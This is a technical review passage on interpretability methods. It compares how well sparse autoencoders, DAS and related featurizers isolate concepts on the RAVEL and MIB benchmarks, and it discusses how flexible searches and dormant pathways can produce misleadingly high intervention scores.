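With the OpenAI SAE, edits to the country gave the intended answer in 88% of runs, the same as the accuracy after reconstruction alone. At layer 1, both figures were 95%. Reconstruction error may account for nearly all the failures to change the country, but it doesn't account for the damage to the continent, which stayed correct in only 53% of runs at layer 5 and 51% at layer 1. A perfect reconstruction with the same features would probably still mix the two attributes.

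The size of the error poorly predicts the damage. The Apollo SAEs, which their developers trained to preserve the model's predictions, have about two and a half times the squared error of the Bloom SAE at layer 5. They still preserve more countries, though fewer continents.

The layer 1 figure of 1% accuracy on countries after reconstruction with one of the Apollo SAEs looks wrong, because edits through the same SAE produced the intended country in 86% of runs and both results depend on the same decoder.

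### Are the features at fault, or the selection?

A weak score could mean that no set of features isolates the concept, or that the researcher picked the wrong set. In GPT-2, an SAE could in principle do as well as DAS if its features spanned the subspaces that DAS found for country and continent. Chaudhary and Geiger trained the mask directly on the desired outputs, so poor selection is a less likely explanation. At layer 1, the mask for the OpenAI SAE copied about 70% of the active features to change the country and about 30% to change the continent. Training apparently found no small group of features that would change one attribute without affecting the other.

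For TPP, selection deserves more of the blame. The 2024 paper ranks feature a for concept c by

I(a, c) = (d_a · P)(a_pos − a_neg)

where d_a is the feature's direction, P the probe's weights, and a_pos and a_neg the feature's average values on examples with and without the concept. Because the probe is linear, this is exactly the feature's contribution to the gap between the probe's average scores for the two groups. But the formula contains nothing about the other classes. A feature for office work might rank high for both accountants and attorneys, and removing it would harm both probes. A ranking that penalized effects on other probes, much as the MDAS loss does for other attributes, might raise TPP scores without a better SAE. The language-model filter can't solve this problem fully, because it only discards features from the list that the ranking supplies.

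Some defenders of SAEs argue mainly that success depends on selecting the right features. One example is *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), which the SAE benchmark *CE-Bench* (2025) cites. Even if the claim in that title is correct, it would not show that SAEs can remove a concept completely, because steering can succeed with a few influential features.

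A second defense is that older results understate what newer designs can do. An earlier study used 16 standard SAEs throughout Pythia-70M to reduce gender bias in a classifier, raising its accuracy at predicting profession from 59% to 88%. Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% with a single TopK SAE, a design that keeps only the most active features. The gains of Matryoshka SAEs on RAVEL also support this defense, and they don't depend on the two tests that Chanin rejects.

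Karvonen and colleagues also checked whether SAE features reflect what a language model has learned, by training SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights. The SAEs from the trained model did much better on SCR, but those from the random copy did better on TPP. They warn that probes on the random copy start from a lower accuracy, which makes the TPP scores hard to compare. But a lower starting accuracy leaves less room for a drop, so it should have reduced the random copy's TPP score. The random copy's higher score fits better with Chanin's doubts about TPP.

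Those doubts also weaken the case against SAEs, because if a perfect SAE can score below flawed ones on SCR, a low score is poor evidence that an SAE's features are bad. The gap on RAVEL, 0.71 for SAEs against 0.87 for MDAS, is more reliable evidence. However, researchers can reuse one SAE for many concepts, while MDAS has to learn new directions for each set of attributes. This saves less work than it seems to, because the mask that selects the SAE's features also needs labelled training examples.

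## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark: matching a model's features to a causal variable

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe and colleagues released in 2025, applies the same test to SAE features, single neurons, principal components and DAS, whereas SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another. A researcher first states a hypothesis about how a model solves a task, written as a small program with named variables. The test checks whether swapping part of an activation changes the model's answer in the same way that swapping one variable changes the program's answer.

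### Tasks and data

MIB uses four language models: Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small. It pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe the tasks as follows:

| Task | Example | Training examples | Test examples (public / private) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
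| Indirect object identification | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" (Mary) | 10,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Addition | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | 34,400 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Subtraction | the same with a difference | 17,400 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Multiple choice | "A box is brown. What color is a box?" with four options | 110 | 50 / 50 |
| School science questions, easy | four options | 2,251 | 1,188 / 1,188 |
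| School science questions, hard | four options | 1,119 | 586 / 586 |
| RAVEL | "Paris is on the continent of" | 100,000 | 1,000 |

MIB pairs each prompt with a fixed counterfactual input, so everyone tests on the same pairs. Researchers can train and tune on the public data, but the leaderboard ranks methods on a private test set. For indirect object identification, the private set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

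The multiple-choice task has only 50 questions in each test set. At a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error would be almost 6 points, so small differences between methods on this task are weak evidence that one is better.

MIB has two tracks, and only the second, causal variable localization, bears on completeness and selectivity. In the first, circuit localization, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is enough to perform a task. Everything outside the circuit gets the values it would have on the counterfactual input, and m is the resulting difference between the logits of the two possible answers. Faithfulness is (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit)), and the organizers compute it for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the connections. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the resulting curve, and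 the circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1. Methods score better on both measures when they reach high faithfulness with few connections. But m compares two answers to a single question, so neither measure would detect damage to a concept that the question doesn't involve.

### What the answer should be after a swap

For two-digit addition, the program uses the method taught in schools. It adds the ones digits, sets a variable called the carry to 1 if their sum is 10 or more and to 0 otherwise, and then adds the carry to the two tens digits. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model has such a variable too. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, the test works like this:

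1. Run the program on the source. The ones digits add up to 7, so the carry is 0.
2. Run the program on the base, but with the carry set to 0. The ones digits still add up to 12, so the last digit is 2. The tens digit is now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, and the expected answer is 32.
3. Run the language model on both prompts and use a featurizer to convert the activations at one layer and token into new coordinates.
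4. In the base's activation, replace the coordinates that supposedly encode the carry with the source's values. Convert the result back with the featurizer's inverse and let the model finish.
5. Count the pair as a success if the model answers 32.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs that succeed. If N(b ← s) is the language model's answer after the swap and H(b ← s) is the program's, then

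IIA = average over all pairs (b, s) of 1[N(b ← s) = H(b ← s)]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

Since 32 isn't the correct answer to either problem, this pair tests completeness and selectivity together. An edit that changes nothing leaves the answer at 42, and one that turns the whole base problem into the source problem gives 77. IIA counts both as failures, so the score alone doesn't show which property the edit lacked.

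The pair is a useful test only because the two carries differ. If the source were 38 + 47, which also has a carry of 1, the expected answer would still be 42, and an edit that did nothing would pass.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* points out that IIA depends on the program only through its answers. Two programs that give the same answers after every swap get the same score, even if they calculate those answers differently. IIA also ignores how strongly the model prefers the expected answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, describe it as a threshold applied to the log odds between the two answers. A swap that barely makes the expected answer the most likely one counts as much as a swap that multiplies its odds by millions, as DAS did on one CausalGym task. That overshoot inflated DAS's scores there, but it can't raise IIA once the model gives the expected answer.

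### Answer position and answer letter

The program for multiple-choice questions has two variables. It first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up the letter at that position. Both variables help determine the same output, so an experiment has to separate them.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* gives an example in which the base prompt contains a statement that coconuts are brown and a question about their color. Its options are labeled X, C, P and A, and "brown" is the second, so the model should answer "C". The source prompt's options are labeled K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct, so its answer is "D".

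If an edit copies only the position, the model should choose the fourth option in the base and answer "A". If it copies only the letter, the model should answer "D", although the base has no option with that label. The test for the position variable therefore fails an edit that also copies the letter. The prompts must differ in both position and labels, because if both used A, B, C and D in that order, the expected answer would be "D" for either variable.

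The test for the letter variable is much less strict. The letter is the model's output, so no later step depends on other information that the edit should have preserved. Copying everything from the source at a late enough point also produces "D", so the position variable is the only real test of selectivity in this task.

### Half the RAVEL prompts should stay the same

MIB's version of RAVEL covers the country, continent and language of cities. In half the pairs, the prompt asks for the attribute that the edit targets, and the answer should change to the source city's value. In the other half, it asks for a different attribute, and the answer should stay the same. IIA is therefore

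½ × (accuracy where the answer should change) + ½ × (accuracy where it should not)

This is the same average as RAVEL's Disentangle score, so an edit that does nothing again scores about 50. The exact baseline depends on p, the share of pairs in the first half whose two cities have the same value for the attribute. If the model answers every unedited prompt correctly, doing nothing scores

½p + ½ = (1 + p) / 2

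With p = 0, doing nothing scores 50. This baseline could be noticeably higher for the continent attribute, because there are few continents. If a quarter of the pairs shared a continent, doing nothing would score 62.5.

As in RAVEL, a perfect copy of the whole activation scores about 50. A score like 57 is hard to interpret without the two separate accuracies, because it could come from an edit that gets 57% right in both halves or from one that changes the target in 14% of pairs and never disturbs anything else. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies would be 57 for the first edit and about 25 for the second.

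### Results on RAVEL

The table gives IIA in percent for MIB's baseline methods. The first number is the mean over layers and sets of counterfactual pairs, and the number in parentheses is for the best layer. The three masking methods all use DBM, the masking method from RAVEL, and differ only in the coordinates DBM selects from.

| Method | Gemma-2: continent | country | language | Llama-3.1: continent | country | language |
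| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Masked neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Masked principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| Masked SAE features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Whole vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

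DAS leads in every column, both on average and at the best layer. Its training pairs presumably have the same mix as the test pairs, which would train it, like MDAS, to preserve the other attributes.

SAE features do slightly worse than neurons, with layer means 1 to 4 points lower. At Gemma-2's best layers, they score one point higher on continent and language but nine points lower on country. SAEs are supposed to provide better units than the activation's original coordinates, but these results don't show that they do.

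Several of these scores are weaker than they first appear, because the baseline is 50. For countries in Gemma-2, masked SAE features average 49 and reach 56 at the best layer, about the same as copying the whole vector (49 and 57), so neither score is evidence that the mask isolated the country. DAS averages 75 on continents, which is halfway from 50 to a perfect score, or less than halfway if many pairs share a continent.

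The layer means also combine how well a method works with how many layers it can work in. In the original RAVEL experiments, the edit was at the city's name. In layers after the model has copied the relevant fact to the end of the prompt, this edit no longer affects the answer, so any featurizer scores about 50. Including these layers pulls every method's mean towards the baseline. Using the best layer's score avoids this, but choosing the highest of many scores favors lucky results.

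### When copying everything is enough

These are the multiple-choice results, in the same format. There are no SAE results for Qwen-2.5.

| Method | Letter: Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 | Position: Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 95 (97) | 94 (100) | 86 (95) | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 78 (100) |
| Masked neurons | 84 (99) | 86 (100) | 46 (94) | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 60 (99) |
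| Masked principal components | 57 (96) | 65 (99) | 22 (76) | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 54 (100) |
| Masked SAE features | 73 (90) | 80 (99) | – | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | – |
| Whole vector | 61 (100) | 77 (100) | 35 (99) | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 49 (99) |

For the letter, copying the whole vector scores 99 or 100 at the best layer in all three models, matching or exceeding DAS. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain why this is possible without isolating the letter. The last layer's output at the last token is the final activation before the model produces its answer, so copying it has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire prompt with the source.

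DAS has much higher layer means for the letter than a full copy does, for example 95 against 61 in Gemma-2. This may be because DAS found the letter in layers where a full copy brings over interfering information. But Tanyel and Ayvaz show that learned directions can also exceed a full copy because their training objective rewards larger effects.

The position scores are better evidence of isolation. At the best layer, DAS beats the full copy by 16 points in Gemma-2 and 23 in Llama-3.1. A full copy can't do well where an activation contains both the position and the letter, because copying the letter too leads to a wrong answer. DAS appears to separate the two after training on only 110 examples.

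In Qwen-2.5, however, copying the full activation also scores 99% on position. This is probably because, at one layer, the edited activation already encodes the position but not yet the letter, so copying all of it transfers only the position. Masked neurons and principal components do just as well there. If this explanation is right, the selectivity comes from the choice of layer, and we can infer little about DAS's featurizer from its score of 100.

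SAE features score lower than the full copy on position, even at their best layer (65 against 77 in Gemma-2 and 65 against 68 in Llama-3.1). Reconstruction error could explain the gap.

### The carry

Arad and colleagues call DAS the best baseline in this track. That holds for most of the table, but not for the carry in Gemma-2:

| Method | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
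| Masked neurons | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Masked principal components | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Masked SAE features | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

All three masking methods beat DAS in Gemma-2, by 8 or 9 points at the best layer. With 1,000 test problems, that gap is too large to attribute to sampling. Masking also beats DAS at Gemma-2's best layer for the answer letter, but the 2-point difference is one question out of 50.

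This doesn't mean that masking found the carry. If the ones digits are random, a carry occurs 45% of the time, so two problems have the same carry about half the time (0.45² + 0.55²). An edit that does nothing gives the expected answer on all such pairs. The benchmark can reduce their share by choosing pairs with different carries, and scores this low suggest that it does. But if a substantial share remains, a score of 30 to 44 is about what one would get by chance.

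A mask can also get these pairs right by copying almost nothing, which is the next best solution if no set of coordinates produces the expected answer when the carries differ. DAS always copies a subspace of some minimum size, so it may disrupt the model more. This would explain DAS's lower score even if no method had isolated the carry.

The result is clearer for Llama-3.1, where DAS reaches 65 at the best layer, 20 points more than the full copy, but still fails on about a third of the problems.

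Gemma-2 may also add numbers without computing a separate carry. In that case the program is the wrong hypothesis about the model, no featurizer could make the swap succeed, and a low IIA is the correct result. The benchmark can't distinguish this case from one where the model has a carry variable that all the methods missed. The same ambiguity affects country and language in RAVEL, but here it is also unclear whether the variable exists at all.

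### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analyzing language models, used MIB for a competition in 2025. According to its call for submissions, *Shared Task* (2025), entrants had from 14 May to 1 August. For the causal variable track, they had to supply a trained featurizer with its inverse, the indices of the relevant coordinates, and code that specified which tokens to edit. The organizers then evaluated the entries on the private test set.

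Four teams submitted ten methods, eight of them for finding circuits. The successful circuit methods combined the scores of several existing techniques or discarded connections whose effects changed sign between samples. Only Hirlimann and colleagues entered the causal variable track, with two extensions of DAS.

DAS rotates the activation and swaps some of the resulting coordinates. The "nonlinear" entry adds a small neural network during training:

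h = GeLU(W₁x)

x̂ = tanh(W₂h)

GeLU is a smooth variant of ReLU, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The matrices W₁ and W₂ are learned. This network can learn to combine features in ways that a weighted sum cannot. The "orthogonal" entry drops the matrices and GeLU and keeps only tanh.

| Variable | Model | DAS | Orthogonal | Nonlinear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continent | Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
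| Country | Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language | Llama-3.1 | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carry | Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |
| Answer letter | Llama-3.1 | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
| Answer position | Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Answer letter | Qwen-2.5 | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
| Answer position | Qwen-2.5 | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |

Arad and colleagues report significant gains over DAS across tasks and models. The table supports this for RAVEL, where both entries raise the layer means by 9 to 12 points, except that the nonlinear one adds 8 on continents. The standard error with 1,000 test prompts is about 1.5 points, so chance doesn't explain these gains. On multiple-choice questions, the gains are at most 4 points, or two questions out of 50. On the carry, the orthogonal entry does no better than DAS.

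The gain for countries is especially interesting because country and language were among the attributes that Huang and colleagues could not separate. At the best layer, the orthogonal entry reaches 79 on both. Since IIA averages the accuracy on two halves of the prompts, the entry must get at least 58% right in each half. An edit that rarely changes the target can't do that, and neither can one that replaces the whole city. This weakens the case that the two attributes are inseparable in principle, though the pairs and models differ from those in the original study.

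It isn't clear that the gain comes from nonlinearity. The two entries score almost the same on RAVEL, so the extra matrices seem to add nothing there. Arad and colleagues write that the nonlinear entry applies its network only during training. If the final edit is just a rotation followed by a swap, it is as linear as the edit in DAS, and the network only helped find a better rotation. The DAS scores come from the benchmark's own baseline, so different training settings could also explain part of the gap.

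The organizers call for further checks on whether the model uses the learned features, because a sufficiently flexible featurizer might itself supply the variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found that nonlinear featurizers keep a high IIA in layers where linear ones fail.

### New methods in 2026

The leaderboard stayed open after the competition, and several papers in 2026 used MIB's tasks to test other ways of finding a variable.

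*PLOT* (2026) uses optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions, to narrow down where in the model a variable might be, so DAS has fewer places to search and takes much less time. The paper tested this on multiple-choice questions with Gemma-2, editing the last token in each of the 26 layers. Masked principal components reached an IIA of 85.7% and masked SAE features 75.6%. MIB's best-layer scores for these two methods, averaged over the letter and the position, are 88.5% and 77.5%. If *PLOT*'s scores are also averages over these two variables, they closely reproduce MIB's.

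The ranking also depends on how scores are summarized across layers. On this task in Gemma-2, principal components beat SAE features when each method is scored at its best layer, but SAE features have the higher average across layers, at 62 against 54.5. The best-layer score is more useful to someone who wants to find a variable anywhere in the model, and the average is more useful to someone who has to work at a given layer.

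*From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations by region, with separate directions in each, instead of using an SAE's single set of directions. It learns this description without concept labels, then selects components with a mask, as MIB does for SAEs. On multiple choice and RAVEL, the method consistently outperforms the unsupervised baselines and is often competitive with supervised ones. The paper's introduction to these experiments claims that the method also surpasses supervised methods, but "often competitive" results don't support that claim.

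A third approach, *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, requires only a list of possible answers and a rule for how the answer should change, whereas DAS requires someone to write the program that labels the training pairs.

For the coconut question, the list of labels is X, C, P and A, in that order. Suppose the model assigns "C" a probability of 0.70 and each of the other labels 0.05. Dividing these by their total, 0.85, gives (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06), so most of the probability is on the second position. After the swap, the base should have the source's distribution over positions. Training adjusts a linear subspace until swapping it has this result.

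For RAVEL, the rule sets the target to the source's distribution if the prompt asks for the targeted attribute, and to the base's own distribution otherwise. This imposes the same selectivity requirement as the two halves of MIB's data. For addition, the list contains the sums with and without a carry, such as 42 and 32 for 17 + 25. Writing this list requires solving the problem first, so little labelling effort is saved.

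Across MIB's tasks, the method does about as well as supervised alignment with the same amount of data and training. It pairs prompts at random and takes all its targets from the model's own predictions, so it doesn't need correct answers. On science questions, its subspace tracked the model's answers, including the wrong ones, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers did.

That result points to a limitation of labels from a program that always solves the task correctly. Suppose a model chooses the second option for the source question when the fourth is correct. An edit that faithfully transfers the model's position variable will make it choose the second option in the base prompt too, but a score based on the program will count this as a failure. MIB requires at least 75% accuracy, which limits how often this can happen but still allows errors on up to a quarter of the prompts.

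## How a high score can mislead: flexible search, dormant pathways and unnatural activations

DAS and its nonlinear extensions search for any swap that produces the required answer. When the search succeeds, the network may contain the variable the researcher had in mind, or the search may have built a route to the answer that the network does not normally use. Researchers have deliberately produced the second case in several studies, and their results suggest which extra measurements can detect it.

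### Searching a network that has learned nothing

A network with random weights has never learned a task, so a high score on it mostly reflects the power of the search. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested Boundless DAS, the version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to copy, on such a network.

The main experiments used Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model based on LLaMA. The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and Alpaca should answer "Yes" if the amount lies within the range. It answers correctly 85% of the time. A program whose only variable is whether the amount exceeds the lower limit reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of up to 90%, and a program that checks both limits reached 86%. Two rival programs, one of which calculates the middle of the range, peaked at 70% and 72%. These scores also need a baseline, because a random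 rotation can score well above zero. At one location, the program that checks both limits scored 83% with the learned rotation and 53% with a random one.

Wu and colleagues then searched the first layer of a LLaMA model of the same size with random weights, which almost never answers "Yes" or "No". IIA ranged from 0 to 69%, depending on the token. Always giving the more common answer would score 66%, so at best the search had made the network output one of the two words regardless of the price. The search could also make the network output "dog" and "give", the words CausalGym later used in its control task.

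The problem appeared on new inputs, where the alignment from the random network scored 0% on every variation of the task. It also scored 0% on a second random network. The alignments from Alpaca transferred much better. Wu and colleagues trained one on the range from $5.49 to $8.49, and it scored 94% on that range and 95% on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", lowered the best score only from 86% to 83%.

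The rotation matrix has 16.8 million adjustable entries (4,096 × 4,096). Wu and colleagues expect this kind of chance structure to become more common in larger models, which have more dimensions to search. Their check covered only the first layer, so it doesn't show how well the search would work in deeper layers of a random network.

### Any network can match any program

Boundless DAS can only rotate an activation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, examines what happens when the featurizer can be any invertible function. The paper proves that some featurizer then gives a perfect IIA between any network and any program for the same task, under five assumptions:

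1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite. This is true of text.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and coordinates to hold the program's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

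The second assumption is less demanding than it sounds. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, it holds with probability 1 for a transformer with random weights. Nearly all the language models discussed here are transformers.

The carry in two-digit addition illustrates the idea of the proof. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, the answer after swapping the carry should be 32.

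1. Each prompt has its own activation, so the activation for 17 + 25 identifies the prompt. A featurizer can therefore calculate the carry from it, put the result in one coordinate, and use the other coordinates to record which prompt it was.
2. The swap changes the carry from 1 to 0. No real prompt has the combination "17 + 25, carry 0", so nothing restricts which unused activation the featurizer's inverse assigns to it.
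3. The inverse assigns it an activation from which the network answers 32.

The featurizer does the arithmetic here, so IIA is perfect whether or not the network computes a carry. Wu and colleagues had written that an IIA of 100% with Boundless DAS would establish a correct causal structure in the model, though perhaps not the only one. The theorem rules out this guarantee for unrestricted featurizers, so if the claim is true for Boundless DAS, it is because the method is restricted to linear subspaces.

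### Can a search find these featurizers?

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable featurizer exists. Finding one from a limited sample could be impossible, so Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear featurizers, using a type of neural network with an exact inverse.

Their first task uses two pairs of short vectors. The answer is "true" if the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. In a small network trained on this task, a linear featurizer found the two equalities in the early layers but did much worse in the third. The nonlinear featurizer was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. Even when the network's weights were random, the most complex featurizers scored above 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

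The second task was indirect object identification, with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The program's one variable records whether the first or second name appears again later in the sentence. Sutter and colleagues counted only the two names as possible answers. Their nonlinear featurizers reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights at every size. The featurizers also did well on the trained 31M and 70M models, which never learn the task, though not as well as on the random ones. The 410M model begins to solve the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer featurizer had a near-perfect IIA throughout training. A linear featurizer's IIA tracked the model's rising accuracy much more closely.

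Some searches failed. One program for the task with four vectors stores the first vector, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every featurizer. With only 1,000 training examples, the nonlinear featurizer could memorize them and scored over 99% on them. With 1.28 million, it didn't exceed 55% even on the training data. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the featurizer's limited capacity. So a low score with a flexible featurizer isn't good evidence that the variable is missing either.

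### Where the usual safeguards stop helping

Held-out data can reveal that a featurizer has memorized its training examples, but only if the split is strict enough. In the main experiment on indirect object identification, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training set. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, the featurizer for the random 410M model failed, while the one for the trained model still scored perfectly. They discuss only the alignment's failure to generalize, but the contrast between the two models suggests that testing on new names, as MIB does for this task, can distinguish a trained network from a random one.

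A strict split stops helping once the featurizer has learned a general rule. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with networks whose internal program they knew. The task was to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)", where each letter stands for the equality of two vectors. One program for it computes "A and B" and "B and C" separately. The other computes B and "A or C". Using swaps during training, they taught one network to follow the first program and another to follow the second. They then tested both programs on each network with newly sampled vectors. These are the approximate scores from the second layer onwards:

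| Program built into the network | Featurizer | IIA for the built-in program | IIA for the rival program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "A and B", "B and C" | linear | 100% | 75% |
| "A and B", "B and C" | nonlinear | near 100% | near 100% |
| B, "A or C" | linear | 100% | 65% |
| B, "A or C" | nonlinear | 100% | 100% |

The nonlinear featurizer worked on held-out vectors, so it had learned to compute the rival program's variables from the information in the activation rather than memorizing them. Success on held-out data can show that a featurizer follows a general rule, but not that the network follows the same rule. This experiment is the most telling in the paper because we know the right answer.

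Control tasks work well for comparing methods, as CausalGym did with DAS and linear probes. But a featurizer that scores 100% on both the real task and the control has a control-task selectivity of 0, even if the network does use the variable. A selectivity of 0 is therefore a reason to distrust the evidence, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the variable.

Restricting the featurizer to linear maps gave the right answer in the table above, but it would miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, and advise choosing case by case. Researchers never settled the same question for probes.

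A flexible featurizer's score on its own task is not enough, so a researcher should also train the featurizer on a copy of the model with random weights and on a rival program, and test every version on new entities. For the nonlinear entry in the BlackboxNLP shared task, for instance, the result on a random copy of Llama-3.1 would show how much the featurizer can achieve without anything the model learned in training.

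### A dormant pathway in two dimensions

A linear restriction doesn't prevent failures from dormant pathways, which can occur even with a single direction. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) combine a direction that carries a concept but doesn't affect the output with one that affects the output but doesn't vary with the concept.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every sentence. If it ever became negative, later layers would favor "are". Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. The base is singular, (1, 0), and the source is plural, (−1, 0):

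| What the patch copies from the source | Edited activation | Effect on the verb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First coordinate | (−1, 0) | none |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0) | none |
| Both coordinates | (−1, 0) | none |
| Value along (1, 1) | (0, −1) | favors "are" |

For the last row, scaling (1, 1) to length 1 gives (0.71, 0.71). The base has a value of 0.71 along this direction and the source has −0.71, so the patch subtracts 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1) from the base. The two sentences differ in the first coordinate, and the second coordinate turns that difference into an effect on the verb.

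A score based only on the output would count this as a success. But a validation probe that reads the first coordinate would get 0, halfway between singular and plural, so completeness would be about 0.5. The same probe would give full completeness to the patch in the first row, even though that patch has no effect on the model. Using both kinds of score would catch both errors in this example.

DAS is likely to find such directions because it optimizes only for an effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues also prove that, under the assumptions of their basic example, the most effective misleading patch gives the two directions equal weight.

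### The same effect in GPT-2

Each layer of a transformer reads a main activation, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it. Part of each layer is a small neural network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). In GPT-2 Small, the MLP has 3,072 hidden units, and a matrix converts their values into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of the hidden space therefore have no effect on the MLP's output.

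Makelov and colleagues tested indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 Small does this task. Some attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in layers 7 and 8 carry information about whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this to select the other name. The MLP in layer 8 contributes little.

DAS nevertheless found an effective direction inside that MLP, and another in the residual stream just after layer 8, where the signal should be. The patches copied values between prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same prompt with the first two names reversed. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed, measured by the difference between the two names' logits. At 100%, the model has no preference on average,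 and above 100% it prefers the wrong name. Parentheses show the share of prompts on which the patch made the model predict the wrong name.

| What the patch copies | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |
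| The whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a part that cannot affect the output by itself. Copying the entire MLP activation even slightly increases the model's confidence in the correct name. In the residual stream, the effect remains in both checks. "Disconnected" is only approximate there, because Makelov and colleagues found no direction disconnected from all later components and instead used directions disconnected from the three attention heads that mainly determine the name.

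Testing on held-out prompts with new names, objects, places and sentence templates didn't reveal the problem with the MLP direction. Searching for a larger subspace didn't help either, since the effect was slightly stronger with 100 dimensions than with one. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they could find a direction with an even larger effect.

How much credit the MLP direction would get depends on the score. It reduced the average odds in favor of the correct name from about 33:1 to roughly 6:1, a sizable effect on a log odds-ratio like CausalGym's. It would get almost no credit under IIA, as used in MIB, because the predicted name rarely changed. But strict measures don't always rule out such directions. In the larger GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found single MLP directions that changed the model's factual answers, for instance making it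 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect again disappeared without the disconnected part, and copying the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

They expect misleading directions in many MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. Such an MLP receives the signal even if it doesn't use it, so its hidden units will usually contain a direction that separates the two cases. Its output matrix will usually provide another direction that can influence later layers. They therefore recommend intervening on the residual stream, because all updates at a token must pass through it.

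### What remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They also argue that the illusions found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

Another example from Makelov and colleagues shows how much can depend on the definition. A network receives a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and adds twice the second value to the third, so its output equals x. The third unit appears to carry the signal, while the first is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant.

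With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, patching along (1, 1, 0) changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly without changing the third unit, so it looks like an illusion.

But we can also describe the network along different axes. The direction (1, 1, 0) contributes x to the output, (1, −1, 0) contributes −x, and the third unit contributes x. We can say that the third unit carries the signal and the contributions of the two directions cancel, or that the first direction carries it and the contributions of the second direction and the third unit cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a rotation makes their illusory direction look like the faithful one.

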